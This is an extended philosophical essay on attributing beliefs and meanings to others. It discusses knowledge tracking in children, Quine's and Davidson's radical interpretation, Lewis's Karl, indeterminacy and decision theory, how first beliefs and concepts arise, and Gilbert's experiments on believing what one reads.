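Evidence from development supports the same conclusion. Toddlers use the word "know" before "think". At three, children can usually say what someone else knows, but they succeed at false-belief tasks only at four or later. Autistic people often have more difficulty with others' beliefs than with what others know. Evidence that adults track knowledge automatically is weaker. In one experiment, people counting dots on the walls of a room made more errors when a figure in the room could see fewer dots than they could, but researchers still disagree about whether the figure was merely directing their attention.

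Phillips and colleagues suggest that we track knowledge so that we can learn from others. Suppose a ball is in one of two boxes and you don't know which. If you realise that someone else knows, you still can't predict where she will look, but you know whom to ask. It also makes sense to ignore people who are wrong or right only by luck, which would explain why we distinguish knowledge from true belief.

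Nagel argues that we also use knowledge to work out what people believe. An absent person could be wrong about where a ball is in countless ways, yet we immediately attribute one particular mistake to her. We saw her watch the ball go into the basket, so we took her to know that it was there. When someone moves it while she is away, we stop taking her to know this, but we still take her to believe it. This explains well how we attribute beliefs to people by watching them. It is less plausible for beliefs we learn of from what people say, since Juliet can tell from a student's answer that he thinks Elizabeth died in 1608 without first crediting him with any knowledge of the date.

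In a related proposal, Phillips and Aron Norby argued in 2019 that an animal understands other minds if it can track what others know and don't know while keeping this separate from its own view of the world. Pierre Jacob objects in Cognition and Culture's *How relevant to the psychology of mindreading is knowledge-first epistemology?* that failing to know something may not be a mental state at all. Suppose a banana is in a box and Sally doesn't know it. She may think the box is empty, never have thought about it, or believe by sheer luck that the banana is there. These cases share only her lack of knowledge, which is also true of things without minds, such as lamp posts.

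Phillips and Norby compare understanding someone to drawing a map of the world as that person sees it. Anne, who knows about the banana, could make a map for Sally by copying her own and leaving the banana out. Jacob points out that this gives Anne only a less complete map of the room. To predict what Sally will do, Anne must also take the map to be how Sally represents the room, which is not part of the map itself. She also needs to know what Sally wants, and wants are not factive, since Sally can want something that isn't the case.

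Jacob accepts that Sally's ignorance may be worth tracking, whether or not it is a mental state. His objection therefore counts against the claim that tracking knowledge and ignorance is enough for understanding minds, but not against the claim that children track knowledge before belief. It also does not apply when the observer is the ignorant one. Phillips and colleagues cite an experiment in which infants did not know which of two boxes held an object, and searched the one an adult pointed to. If they did so because they took the adult to know where it was, they were tracking knowledge that she had and they lacked. But they may have learned only that things tend to be where adults point.

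## Working out beliefs and meanings together

When the woman with the umbrella says "it's going to rain", her neighbour learns what she believes only because he speaks English. If she had said "sorra", in a language he had never heard, he would have learned at most that she thought something was true. To find out what she believed, he would have to know what "sorra" means. The natural way to learn that is to notice when she says it, but this helps only if he knows what she believes at the time. If it then rains, "sorra" might mean that it will rain, or it might mean that it will stay dry and she was wrong.

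An interpreter therefore seems to need a speaker's beliefs to learn her meanings, and her meanings to learn her beliefs. Suppose the neighbour asks her about the weather every morning, and she always answers "sorra" or "pell". She says "sorra" before 90% of wet days and "pell" before 90% of dry ones. Let e be the proportion of mornings on which she is wrong. If "sorra" means that it will rain and "pell" that it will stay dry, she says "sorra" before a wet day with frequency 1 − e, so e is 0.1. If the meanings are reversed, she says "sorra" before a wet day with frequency e, so e is 0.9. Both combinations fit her answers equally well, and another thousand mornings with the same pattern would not show which is right.

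The neighbour can choose between them only by assuming something about e. If he assumes that she is right more often than not, "sorra" means rain. This is a simple case of the *principle of charity*, the rule that an interpreter should assume that an agent is largely rational and right about its surroundings. He seems to need this assumption. If she were right exactly half the time, she would say "sorra" as often before dry days as before wet ones, and nobody could learn the word by comparing it with the weather.

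### Quine's rabbit

In *Word and Object* (1960), W. V. Quine imagined a linguist translating a language that has no known relatives and no bilingual speakers, a task he called *radical translation*. A rabbit runs past and someone says "Gavagai". The linguist guesses that this means "rabbit", then tests the guess by asking "Gavagai?" in various situations and seeing whether people agree. He doesn't yet know which response means yes, but he can repeat to people what they have just said, and their usual reply is probably agreement.

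Quine wanted to do this without attributing beliefs to anyone. He defined the *stimulus meaning* of a sentence by the patterns of stimulation that would prompt a speaker to agree to it or reject it. But beliefs affect stimulus meaning too. In one of his examples, the local people know of a fly that stays near rabbits. A man who glimpses the fly may agree to "Gavagai?", while a linguist who sees only the fly would not say "rabbit". The man's agreement depends on both the meaning of "gavagai" and his beliefs about flies.

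Suppose the linguist gets past this and finds that people agree to "Gavagai?" just when they think a rabbit is there. He still doesn't know that the word applies to rabbits. Wherever there is a rabbit, there is also an undetached part of a rabbit, and a brief stage in a rabbit's life. Pointing can't separate these, because anyone who points to a rabbit also points to a part of one. The linguist might point to an ear and then to a foot and ask whether this is the same gavagai as that, but he needs the local word for "same" to ask it. If people say yes, "gavagai" may mean "rabbit" and the other word "same", or "gavagai" may mean "rabbit part" and the other word "belongs to the same animal as". Quine concluded that several incompatible translations could fit everything people were disposed to say, and that there would be no fact about which was right.

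Quine did rule out some translations. If a translation has people calmly asserting obvious contradictions, he thought it more likely that the translation was bad than that the people were so silly. He applied the same rule to speakers of our own language. In a passage quoted in *A New Approach to Charity*, he says that interpreting a neighbour differs from radical translation only in that we have to deliberately suspend our habit of taking the neighbour's words to mean what ours do. Bennett, in *Davidson Review*, discusses a speaker who uses "connive" to mean conspire. If he says that two directors connived to rig a sale, it is usually more sensible to conclude that he is mistaken about the word than that he thinks they ignored someone else's wrongdoing.

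### Davidson's procedure

Donald Davidson developed Quine's project into *radical interpretation*, in which the interpreter works out beliefs and meanings at the same time. His starting point is the attitude of holding a sentence true. This is itself a kind of belief, but an interpreter can often recognise it before she knows what the sentence means, just as the neighbour could tell that the woman thought "sorra" was true. A speaker holds a sentence true because of what it means and what he believes, so each observation tells the interpreter about the combination. She then proceeds roughly as follows:

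1. Find out which sentences the speaker holds true, and in what circumstances.
2. Assume that he is mostly consistent and mostly right about what is going on around him.
3. Look for meanings that make most of those sentences true in the circumstances in which he holds them true.
4. Use these meanings to work out what he believes, including where he is mistaken.

She begins with logical words. If he holds a compound sentence true exactly when he holds both of its parts true, the word joining them probably means "and". She then moves to sentences such as "it's raining", which people hold true at some times and not at others. She ends with sentences about history or physics, which have no simple connection with the speaker's surroundings.

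The interpreter can't assign meanings one sentence at a time, because a language has unlimited sentences and the speaker will use only a few. Davidson (1967), in *Truth and Meaning*, proposed that she look for a theory of truth like the one the logician Alfred Tarski devised for formal languages. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson*, Davidson thought that such a theory, suitably modified, could explain how the meanings of sentences depend on the meanings of words. The theory has a limited number of rules about words and how they combine, and from these the interpreter can derive when each sentence is true. For instance, "Es regnet" is true, when someone says it, if and only if it is raining nearby. Changing the rule for one word therefore affects every sentence that contains it, which makes it harder to explain away an awkward observation by inventing a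 special meaning.

### The herdsman's goat

Suppose an interpreter is learning a herdsman's language. She already knows how he shows agreement and disagreement, and she makes five observations:

1. At noon there is a goat in the field, and he says "Bado ni".
2. There is a goat in the house, and he says "Bado ke".
3. At noon there is a sheep in the field, and he says "Sulu ni". When she asks "Bado ni?", he disagrees.
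4. There is a sheep in the house, and he says "Sulu ke".
5. At dusk there is a sheep at the far end of the field, and he says "Bado ni".

The obvious interpretation is that "bado" means goat, "sulu" means sheep, "ni" means in the field and "ke" means in the house. This makes everything he says true except his last remark. It is better to conclude that he falsely believes there is a goat in the field, since anyone might make that mistake in bad light. Supposing that "bado" means "goat, or sheep at dusk" would make the remark true, but it would complicate the rule for the word merely to save him from an ordinary error. She can test her conclusion by seeing whether he is surprised and says "Sulu ni" when he walks over to the animal.

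In the morning he stands beside the same animal in full sunlight and says "Bado ni" again. The interpreter now notices that it is a ram with large horns. The two goats had horns, and the sheep she saw earlier did not. If "bado" means horned animal and "sulu" means hornless animal, everything he said was true, including his remark at dusk. She could test this further with a hornless goat, which he should call "sulu" if she is right.

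Suppose, using invented figures, that she had considered both interpretations from the start and thought "goat" nine times as likely as "horned animal", because short words for farm animals are common. The remarks in the first four observations are about equally likely on either interpretation. If "bado" means goat, he had a 0.2 chance of mistaking the distant sheep for one at dusk. If it means horned animal, he had a 0.8 chance of making out the horns. His remark at dusk therefore lowers the odds in favour of "goat" from 9 to 9 × 0.2/0.8 = 2.25, so she should still think that he made a mistake. But from a yard away in sunlight, his chance of mistaking a sheep for a goat is perhaps 0.01, and his chance of recognising a horned animal is 0.99. The odds fall to 2.25 × 0.01/0.99, or about 0.023, which is 44 to 1 in favour of "horned animal".

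The calculation relies on charity only for the figures 0.2 and 0.01, the rates at which the herdsman goes wrong. They differ because people make more mistakes at dusk. So the interpreter is not simply trying to make as many of his remarks true as she can. Richard Grandy argued in 1973 that doing this would sometimes give the wrong answer. In his example, Paul arrives at a party and says that the man with a martini is a philosopher. The only man he can see with a martini glass is drinking water and is not a philosopher, but a philosopher is drinking a martini in the garden, out of Paul's sight. Paul obviously means the man in front of him and is wrong, even though taking him to mean the man in the garden would make his remark true. Grandy's *principle of humanity* is that we should attribute to a speaker the beliefs that a person like us would have in the speaker's position, including the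 mistaken ones.

Davidson made the stronger claim that nobody could have mostly false beliefs. He argued that a person's belief is about goats only because of its place among many other beliefs, such as that goats are animals and eat grass. Without these, we would have no reason to say that the person was wrong about *goats*. McGinn (1986), in *Radical interpretation and epistemology*, objects that if interpretation were necessarily charitable, traditional sceptical worries about the external world and other minds would not even arise, which he thinks absurd. This would not have troubled Davidson, who later used charity to argue against the sceptic. But the herdsman's interpreter needs only the weaker, ordinary assumption that people can usually recognise a goat when they are standing next to it.

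### Lewis's Karl

Davidson, who denied that creatures without language have beliefs, made speech the main evidence. In *Radical Interpretation* (1974), David Lewis gives a version of the problem in which speech has no special place at the start. He imagines that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl, including how he moves, what light and sound reach him, what each part of his brain does, and what would have happened had things been different. From these facts we have to work out his beliefs and desires as we would express them, the same beliefs and desires as he would express them, and what his sentences mean.

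Nobody could ever be in this position, and Lewis is not proposing a method for anthropologists. He wants to know how the physical facts about Karl determine what he believes, and uses the interpreter who knows everything physical to dramatise the question. He assumes that two people who were exactly alike physically could not differ in what they believe, want or mean. The interpreter's remaining resources are six principles, which Lewis thinks are part of what everyone tacitly knows about people:

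- *Charity*: Karl believes and desires what he ought to, given his life. Lewis suggests that Karl's way of learning from evidence and his basic values should be roughly ours, so that we also attribute to him the errors we would have made with his evidence.
- *Rationalization*: Karl's beliefs and desires give him good reasons for how he moves. Lewis hoped to state this using expected utility.
- *Truthfulness*: Karl's beliefs and desires about speech fit a convention of speaking truly. If "Ionlay!" means that a lion is present, he wants not to say it unless there is one, expects others to want the same, and believes there is a lion when he hears it.
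- *Generativity*: a limited and reasonably simple set of rules gives the meanings of all his sentences.
- *Manifestation*: unless Karl has a reason to deceive or keep a secret, the sentences we could get him to utter normally express things he strongly believes.
- *Triangle*: Karl believes a proposition equally strongly whether we express it in his language or in ours.

Lewis uses the principles to compare two orders in which an interpreter could work out Karl's beliefs, desires and meanings. In the first, which he bases on Davidson, the interpreter makes an initial guess at Karl's beliefs from Charity, uses Manifestation to find which sentences Karl holds true, and then solves for beliefs and meanings together by balancing Charity against Generativity. She then works out what Karl wants from how he behaves, and repeats the process until the answers stop changing. Lewis prefers to start with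 everything Karl does and all the evidence Karl has had, and to find his beliefs and desires from Rationalization and Charity. At this stage, the interpreter treats Karl's speech like any other movement to be explained. She then uses Truthfulness and Generativity to find what his sentences mean. How Karl would express his beliefs in his own language follows from these beliefs, desires and meanings.

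On Davidson's order, the interpreter would ask at the same time what "bado" means and whether the herdsman was wrong about the animal. On Lewis's, she would first ask whether he treats it as a goat, for example whether he milks it with the goats or puts it with the rams. Lewis objects that Davidson's order neglects both how people act when they aren't speaking and speech as a social practice. This seems right for beliefs about goats and rain. It is less convincing for a belief such as that Elizabeth I died in 1603, which hardly affects anything Karl does except what he says and writes. To explain why he says and writes those things, the interpreter would have to credit him with beliefs about what they will convey to others, so she would already be working on meanings. Lewis allows for this. If the problem cannot be divided, the interpreter, who is imaginary and has plenty of time, can try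 every complete solution and see which fits all six principles.

Lewis later decided that he had concentrated too much on the individual. Lewis (1983), in *Philosophical Papers*, compares Karl to a mass-produced calculator. In calculators of that model, a certain hardware state counts as storing a particular number in register 17 because of what the state normally does. If a fault in one calculator stops the state from doing this, the number is still in the register, although we couldn't tell from that calculator alone. Similarly, Karl may count as believing he is a fool because he is in the state that plays the role of that belief in most people, even if the state has odd effects in him. An interpreter should therefore look for the scheme that works best for Karl's kind as a whole, and then apply it to Karl.

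### When two interpretations fit everything

Quine's rabbit parts are an example of *indeterminacy*, where more than one interpretation fits the evidence and the principles. Davidson gave a simpler example. Suppose everything has exactly one shadow. We would normally say that "Wilt" refers to the man Wilt and that "is tall" applies to tall things. But we could instead say that "Wilt" refers to Wilt's shadow and that "is tall" applies to the shadows of tall things. "Wilt is tall" is then true in exactly the same circumstances as before. If we reinterpret all the other words in the same way, we can't tell the two schemes apart by any sentence the speaker could utter.

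Lewis accepts that this can happen with the parts of sentences. He also accepts that when no interpretation satisfies all the principles perfectly, several different compromises may be equally good, as with the confused desires of a compulsive thief. But he refuses to accept that two interpretations could satisfy every principle perfectly and yet disagree about what Karl believes or what his whole sentences mean. If someone proved that the principles allowed this, Lewis says, they would have proved that "we have not yet found all the constraints", so he would look for another principle. He holds this view as a matter of faith and calls it his credo.

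He soon had reason to look for one. Suppose the herdsman will never travel more than a hundred miles, and "bado" does mean goat after all. Another interpretation is that it means "goat within a hundred miles of here, or sheep anywhere further away". When he says that all bado have beards, he believes on the usual interpretation that distant goats have beards, and on the other that distant sheep do. Nothing he says or does near home will distinguish these. (He could be asked about faraway animals, but he would answer in words that we can reinterpret in the same way.)

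In 1983, Lewis added that some contents are more *eligible* than others to be what people believe and want. Goats belong together in a way that a mix of nearby goats and distant sheep does not, so we should prefer to attribute beliefs about goats rather than about the mix. He also thought we should not interpret anyone as having a basic desire that is for a long life if he was not born on a Monday, but for a life lasting an even number of weeks if he was. In *Radical Misinterpretation*, Elliott defends Lewis's theory and points out that this preference was only one of several limits Lewis placed on what people can sensibly believe and want. Another was that a basic craving for a saucer of mud would be unintelligible.

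We use this preference to interpret one another, and without it the herdsman's words could mean almost anything about places he never visits. But we don't get the preference from observing him. A person who classified nearby goats with distant sheep would look the same to us, and we would misinterpret him.

Davidson worried less about indeterminacy. He compared rival interpretations to the Fahrenheit and Centigrade scales, which use different numbers to record the same temperatures. The comparison suits Wilt and his shadow, but it seems wrong for the herdsman, because he is right about distant animals under one interpretation and wrong under the other.

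### Can choices supply the beliefs?

Lewis's preferred order starts from behaviour, so it matters whether behaviour can reveal beliefs without help from language. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson argue in *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory* that it cannot do so on existing decision theories. Ramsey's method fails here because the agent has to understand the gambles, which is why Davidson rejected it. Davidson and Lewis both relied on Richard Jeffrey's theory, in which a person ranks propositions by how much she would like each to be true. Davidson proposed that an interpreter could begin with sentences she did not yet understand, by finding out which of them the speaker would prefer to be true.

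Hattiangadi and Stefánsson object that preferences in Jeffrey's theory fix only the product of probability and utility. They imagine an agent called Karla, who thinks snow likelier in one of two cities, and argue that her preferences may not reveal which. A simplified version with invented figures shows why. Suppose there are three possibilities for the winter, and two interpretations of what Karla thinks and wants:

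| Possibility | Probability, interpretation A | Utility, interpretation A | Probability, interpretation B | Utility, interpretation B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow only in London | 0.30 | 2 | 0.45 | 1.33 |
| Snow only in Copenhagen | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Snow in both or neither | 0.30 | −2 | 0.15 | −4 |

We get B from A by multiplying each probability by 1 + u/4, where u is the utility in A, and dividing the utility by the same amount. The product of probability and utility therefore stays the same for each outcome, at 0.6, 0 and −0.6. In Jeffrey's theory, the utility of learning that one of several things will happen is the sum of their products divided by the sum of their probabilities. Learning that it will snow in just one of the cities is worth 0.6/0.7 = 0.86 on A and 0.6/0.85 = 0.71 on B. On both, Karla likes this news less than snow only in London and more than snow only in Copenhagen.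 Her ranking of all such news is the same on A and B, but on A she thinks snow only in Copenhagen is more likely than snow only in London, and on B she thinks the reverse.

The trick works only if the two possibilities differ in utility. Otherwise we would multiply both probabilities by the same number, and their order would not change. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson's example pairs each snowfall with a successful career, so it works only if Karla also cares where it snows. They state the result more generally, but the trick still works in many cases. The role of utility also explains a remedy they mention, which is to assume that there is no limit to how good or bad an outcome could be for Karla. Any such adjustment would then make some probability negative. They doubt that people's desires are unlimited in this way.

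The same uncertainty then affects how we interpret language. Suppose Karla holds a sentence true when she believes it to a degree above 0.5. If one interpretation gives two of her sentences degrees of 0.6 and 0.4, and the other gives them 0.4 and 0.6, the interpreter doesn't know which sentence she holds true, and so has no definite set of sentences to apply Davidson's principle of charity to.

Decision theorists have ways to determine the probabilities, but Hattiangadi and Stefánsson argue that each requires too much of Karla or of her interpreter. In Savage's theory, Karla must have preferences about acts that would lead to the same consequence whatever happened, even if a meteorite killed everyone, and no real act is like that. Richard Bradley's solution requires her to have preferences between conditionals, such as "if it's chicken, there will be white wine" and "if it's beef, there will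 be beer". We can't offer her a choice between the conditionals themselves, only between meals such as chicken with wine and beef with beer. James Joyce adds facts about which propositions she believes more strongly, which is what the interpreter was trying to discover. Natural contents don't help either, because A and B are about the same snow in the same cities.

Elliott replies that Lewis never meant to read beliefs off preferences, or preferences off choices. He thinks the 1974 paper encouraged this misunderstanding, partly because Lewis was answering Davidson, and notes that Lewis later called the paper "too behaviouristic". On Elliott's account, beliefs and desires are inner states that we identify by their typical causes as well as their effects, so we should ask what Karl would do after seeing different things. Karl may fear clowns even if he never sees one, because he is in a state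 that would make him run if he did.

Elliott also shows that choices can mislead us about preferences. Karl is cycling along a path and sees another cyclist coming towards him on the wrong side. He would rather change lanes than carry on and let the other cyclist go round him, and he would rather carry on than stop. To find out whether he prefers carrying on to stopping, we might take away the option of changing lanes. But if Karl discovers that he can't change lanes, he may suppose that the other cyclist can't either, and stop. His choice would then reflect this new belief rather than his original preference.

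This is a good defence of Lewis against the charge that he needed one of these theorems, but we don't yet know what Karla thinks about the snow. Interpretations A and B give her the same preferences now, and will still do so if she learns something new and updates her probabilities in the standard way. If she learns that it will snow in exactly one of the two cities, her probability for London rises to 0.43 on A and 0.53 on B, but on both she still hopes for London. We can't distinguish the interpretations by watching how her preferences respond to evidence, however long we watch.

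We can choose between them by assuming, as Lewis does, that Karla learns from evidence roughly as we do. If every forecast she has seen favours Copenhagen, a person who reasoned as we do would think Copenhagen more likely, so we should prefer A. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson object that the interpreter can't use this assumption until she knows what Karla took the forecasts to show and what Karla believed before seeing them. Elliott answers that the interpreter need not know these things first. A state counts as the experience of seeing something round partly because round things usually cause it, and partly because it leads to the beliefs and actions we would expect of someone who has seen something round. Experiences, beliefs and desires get their contents together, from their places in a network that is connected to the physical world by what causes experiences and by the actions that result.

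### Whether the circle is vicious

Elliott's answer seems to meet the charge of circularity. If x + y = 10 and x − y = 4, we can't get x from either equation alone without knowing y, or y without knowing x, but the two equations together give x = 7 and y = 3. The interpreter's circle would be vicious only if she had to settle all the speaker's beliefs before starting on his meanings, or the reverse. She can work on both at once, because each remark she hears limits which combinations of beliefs and meanings are possible.

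Comparing the interpreter to someone solving a set of equations makes her position look better than it is. Each equation might be something we had measured, but the neighbour who concluded that "sorra" meant rain had measured only how often the woman said it on wet and dry days, and had to assume that she was usually right. There is also no guarantee that the interpreter has enough constraints to leave a single solution. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson think it foolhardy to hope that a better decision theory will provide them. Elliott acknowledges that Lewis only sketched the principles, and Lewis expected the causal roles of beliefs and desires to leave their contents badly underdetermined without further limits on what people can reasonably think and want.

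An interpreter can check some of her assumptions separately. If she isn't sure whether the herdsman can tell a goat from a sheep at dusk, she can put food beside the distant goats and none beside the sheep, and see which way he walks when he is hungry. She learns something about his eyesight without using a word of his language, although she has to assume he wants the food.

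## Whether believing a proposition requires already understanding it

The herdsman's interpreter already had plenty of beliefs when she began, but small children have to acquire theirs. Suppose a child's first belief is that the cat is asleep. Presumably she has to understand this before she can believe it, and she can hardly understand it without already having some beliefs about cats or sleep. But then the belief that the cat is asleep is not her first.

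The worry is easier to examine as a numbered argument. *Grasping* a proposition means understanding what would have to be the case for it to be true. A *concept* is what someone needs in order to think of things as belonging to a kind, such as cats.

1. An agent can believe a proposition only if it already grasps that proposition.
2. It can grasp a proposition only if it already has the concepts that make it up.
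3. It can have a concept only if it already holds some beliefs that use the concept.
4. Therefore it can hold a belief only if it already holds others, and no belief could be its first.

The conclusion must be false, because children do come to believe things. Yet each premise has some support. A tourist who reads a Hungarian sentence aloud from a phrase book does not come to believe it. Someone who has never heard of lending money can't believe that her neighbour has paid off his mortgage. If a man told us that cats are a kind of number, we would doubt that he had the concept of a cat.

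### Learning many things at once

In section 141 of *On Certainty*, Ludwig Wittgenstein wrote that when we first begin to believe anything, we believe a whole system of propositions rather than a single one, and that "Light dawns gradually over the whole." On this reply, believing, grasping and having concepts may still require one another, but none has to be in place before the others, because things that require one another can begin together. For example, neither member of a couple can be a spouse unless the other is, and both become spouses at the moment they marry.

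The comparison shows that a first set of beliefs is possible, but not how a child gets one. Wittgenstein's word "gradually" is more useful here, because a child doesn't acquire a system of beliefs about cats all at once. Dennett cites a puzzle by the philosopher David Sanford: every mammal has a mammal for a mother, so there can't have been a first mammal, yet mammals have not always existed. The answer is that the ancestors of mammals are less and less like mammals the further back we go, and no single generation marks the change.

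Likewise, there may be no sharp line between having a belief and not having one. A baby turns towards a purring noise. Later she reaches out to stroke whatever is purring, and later still she says "cat" when she sees a cat, a small dog or a fur hat. Eventually she stops calling the hat a cat, and expects cats to run away when she chases them. It is not quite right to say that she believes anything about cats at first, but by the end she plainly does. She did not need the whole concept of a cat to move from any stage to the next.

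### Grasping a proposition in part

Adults also believe things they only partly understand. In "Individualism and the Mental" (1979), Tyler Burge described a man who has had arthritis for years. He correctly believes that it affects his wrists and fingers, that stiff joints are a symptom of it, and that it is better to have arthritis than liver cancer. He then feels a pain in his thigh and tells his doctor that his arthritis has spread there. The doctor explains that arthritis is an inflammation of the joints, so nobody can have it in the thigh. The patient accepts this and asks what else might be wrong.

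We would naturally say that the man in Burge's example mistakenly believed he had arthritis in his thigh. If so, he had a belief about arthritis without fully understanding what arthritis is. The example therefore counts against premise 2 if having a concept means fully understanding it.

We sometimes reinterpret what people say, as when someone says "connive" but means "conspire". The patient could likewise have used "arthritis" for any such pain in a joint or limb, and so believed something true about that wider class of ailments. But he treats the doctor as knowing more than he does about the thing he was worried about, and doesn't reply that he was using the word in his own way.

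Burge then imagined the same man, with the same bodily history, in a community where everyone, including doctors, also applies "arthritis" to certain ailments of the thigh. Burge argued that the man would then have no belief about arthritis, because nobody around him has that concept. His beliefs depend partly on how other people use his words. An observer who examined only his body and brain could not tell which of the two beliefs he had.

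This account explains well how people believe things about illnesses, taxes or subatomic particles, but it helps less with a child's first belief. The patient can borrow the concept of arthritis only because he already has many beliefs, including the belief that doctors know about such things. But the gradual story about cats requires only that the child can partly grasp a concept, and if the patient can do that, so can the child.

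### Believing what one does not yet understand

The anthropologist Dan Sperber rejects premise 1 for a large class of beliefs. His *Intuitive and Reflective Beliefs* (1997) distinguishes two ways of believing a proposition. A person treats an *intuitive belief* as plain fact, using it freely in reasoning and action without thinking about why she holds it. For example, if she sees leaves under a bare tree, she immediately believes that the tree has lost its leaves. A *reflective belief* is embedded in another belief that gives a reason for accepting it, such as the belief that a trustworthy person said so.

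In one of his examples, young Lisa hears her science teacher say that there are millions of suns in the universe. Until now she has thought "the Sun" was the name of a single object. She comes to believe intuitively that he said there are millions of "suns" and, because she trusts him, that there are millions of suns, whatever he means by the word. She also guesses that suns must be like the Sun. She lacks the teacher's concept of a sun, so she cannot yet believe intuitively what he believes. But by ordinary standards she does believe that there are millions of suns, since she will say so, agree when others say so, and conclude that there are a great many of them.

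Sperber argues that Lisa can't separate the teacher's statement from the thought that contains it and store it with her other facts, because she lacks a concept that the statement expresses. People can quote words for concepts they don't yet have, just as a writer can quote a foreign word in an English sentence. A thought that contains such a quotation can't become an intuitive belief until the person understands the quoted word.

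Sometimes that never happens. A boy called Bob learns at Sunday school that the Father, the Son and the Holy Ghost are one. He knows each word but has only the vaguest idea of what it would be for the three to be one. Sperber warns against saying that Bob doesn't really believe it, because then religious mysteries and many of the other things that anthropologists study would by definition not be beliefs. In other cases the wrapping becomes unnecessary. In *Believing Maurice Bloch on doubting, doubting him on believing*, Sperber gives the example of a child who learns that there are negative numbers. They don't fit her idea of numbers, and at first she accepts them because her teacher says so.

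François Recanati disagreed in "Can We Believe What We Do Not Understand?", published in the same issue of *Mind & Language*. He argued that what such people accept has a determinate content and that they believe it in the ordinary way. Lisa's thought can be about suns because she uses the word as her teacher does, even though she can't say what it means. On this view she simply believes that there are millions of suns, though she doesn't fully grasp the content of that belief.

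Recanati's description is simpler, and it suits Lisa, whose teacher means something definite. It suits Bob less well, because his teacher may be as puzzled about the Trinity as he is. Sperber's distinction also helps predict what people will do. Most of us believe that the prime factors of 9,139 are 13, 19 and 37 only in the sense that we would trust the person who told us, or a calculation on paper. We would not notice if someone relied on a different answer, but we would be startled to find leaves on a tree we thought was bare.

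Neither account explains a person's first beliefs, because Lisa and Bob must already believe that their teachers are trustworthy. Sperber accepts that intuitive beliefs use concepts the believer has, so Premise 1 still applies to the beliefs a child must start with.

### Contents without sentences, and concepts without beliefs

Premise 2 treats a proposition as something like a sentence, made up of parts that an agent needs to understand separately. Robert Stalnaker rejected this picture in *Inquiry* (1984). He held that the content of a belief is a way of dividing possibilities, so to believe that the cat is asleep is to rule out the possibilities in which it isn't. A baby who creeps past the cat and a biologist who knows what happens in its brain while it sleeps can rule out the same possibilities, though they may share few concepts.

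Roughly, an agent excludes a possibility if it is disposed to act in ways that would serve its wants if that possibility were not actual. This fits what we learn by watching, because we can often see which possibilities an animal is prepared for, whether or not anything in its head resembles a sentence.

Stalnaker's account has an awkward consequence for mathematics. In every possible situation, 9,139 is the product of 13, 19 and 37, and two and two make four. Neither proposition excludes any possibilities, so they count as a single proposition. Yet a person can believe that two and two make four and have no idea of the factors of 9,139. Stalnaker suggested that such a person lacks a belief about symbols. She does not know that the sentence "9,139 = 13 × 19 × 37" is true, and there are possible situations in which that sentence means something false. This seems plausible for someone checking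 a sum on paper. It is less convincing for someone who sees that seven sweets won't divide equally between two children, because she seems to be thinking about sweets.

Fred Dretske and Jerry Fodor attacked premise 3 instead. They argued that an inner state can be about cats because of its causal connection with cats, even if the agent has no general beliefs about them. Similarly, a fuel gauge indicates how much petrol is in the tank without indicating anything else about petrol. In *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), Dretske held that a signal carries the information that something is a cat only if the probability that it is a cat is 1 given the signal and what the receiver already knows, and would be lower without the signal.

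The condition is so strict that it makes mistakes hard to explain. Suppose a certain state in the child occurs when she sees a cat, but one time in ten a fur hat causes it instead. Given the state, the probability of a cat is 0.9, so the state does not carry the information that there is a cat. The probability of a cat or a fur hat is 1, so the state does carry the information that there is one or the other. If the state represents whatever it carries information about, the child who looks at the hat is not wrong, because she has correctly represented a cat or a fur hat.

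Dretske proposed that the state gets its content while the child is learning, when a parent makes sure that only cats set it off. Afterwards the hat can set it off by mistake. Fodor objected that the hat *would* have set it off during the lessons if anyone had shown it to her, so the lessons don't establish that the state is about cats alone. His own answer, in *Psychosemantics* (1987), is that hats cause the state only because cats do, and not the other way round. If cats stopped causing it, hats would stop too, but cats would still cause it if the child learned to tell hats from cats.

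Fodor's asymmetry gives the right result for cats and hats, but it needs an explanation that doesn't rely on the child believing that cats and hats are different. Indication is also not enough for belief, because a fuel gauge indicates the fuel level but has no beliefs. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Dretske required that a state guide what the agent does because of what it indicates, as when a child reaches out to stroke the cat.

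Premise 3 now looks weak for cats, because a child can probably respond to cats as a kind before she has any general opinions about them. It is much more plausible for mortgages and arthritis, which have no characteristic look or sound, but by the time she thinks about those, she has other beliefs to build on and other people to rely on.

### Whether understanding already involves accepting

The argument also assumes that understanding comes before believing. Descartes held something like this view. He thought that we first entertain an idea and then decide whether to accept it. Spinoza thought that we accept an idea in the act of understanding it, and that rejecting it takes a further step. The psychologist Daniel Gilbert argued in the 1990s that Spinoza was right. If so, tired or distracted people should tend to believe what they have just understood, because they don't reach the step of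 rejecting it.

Gilbert, Douglas Krull and Patrick Malone tested this in "Unbelieving the Unbelievable" (1990). Participants thought they were learning Hopi words. They read statements such as "A monishna is a star", and a moment later the word "true" or "false" usually appeared. On some trials a tone sounded just afterwards, and they had to press a button as fast as they could. Later they had to say which statements had been true and which false.

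Without interruptions, participants correctly identified 55 per cent of both the true and the false statements. With interruptions, accuracy hardly changed for true statements (58 per cent) but fell to 35 per cent for false ones. When interrupted, participants also more often remembered false statements as true. If people had stored each statement neutrally and then labelled it, interruption should have damaged memory for both labels.

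In "You Can't Not Believe Everything You Read" (1993), Gilbert, Romin Tafarodi and Malone used a task closer to ordinary life. Seventy-one participants read reports of two robberies as the text moved across a screen. They knew that sentences in black were true and sentences in red were false. The false sentences made one robber's crime sound worse and the other's sound less serious. Half the participants also had to watch for a particular digit in a row of numbers. These distracted readers recommended about 11 years in prison for the robber whom the false sentences made look worse, and about 6 years for the other. Readers without the extra task recommended about 7 and 6 years, respectively.

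In "Believe It or Not" (2005), Uri Hasson, Joseph Simmons and Alexander Todorov identified a weakness in the earlier design. Learning that a monishna is *not* a star tells a participant almost nothing about what it is, so there is little to remember. But learning that someone does not own a television suggests something about how he lives. When Hasson and his colleagues used statements that were informative if false, interruption no longer impaired people's memory that the statements were false.

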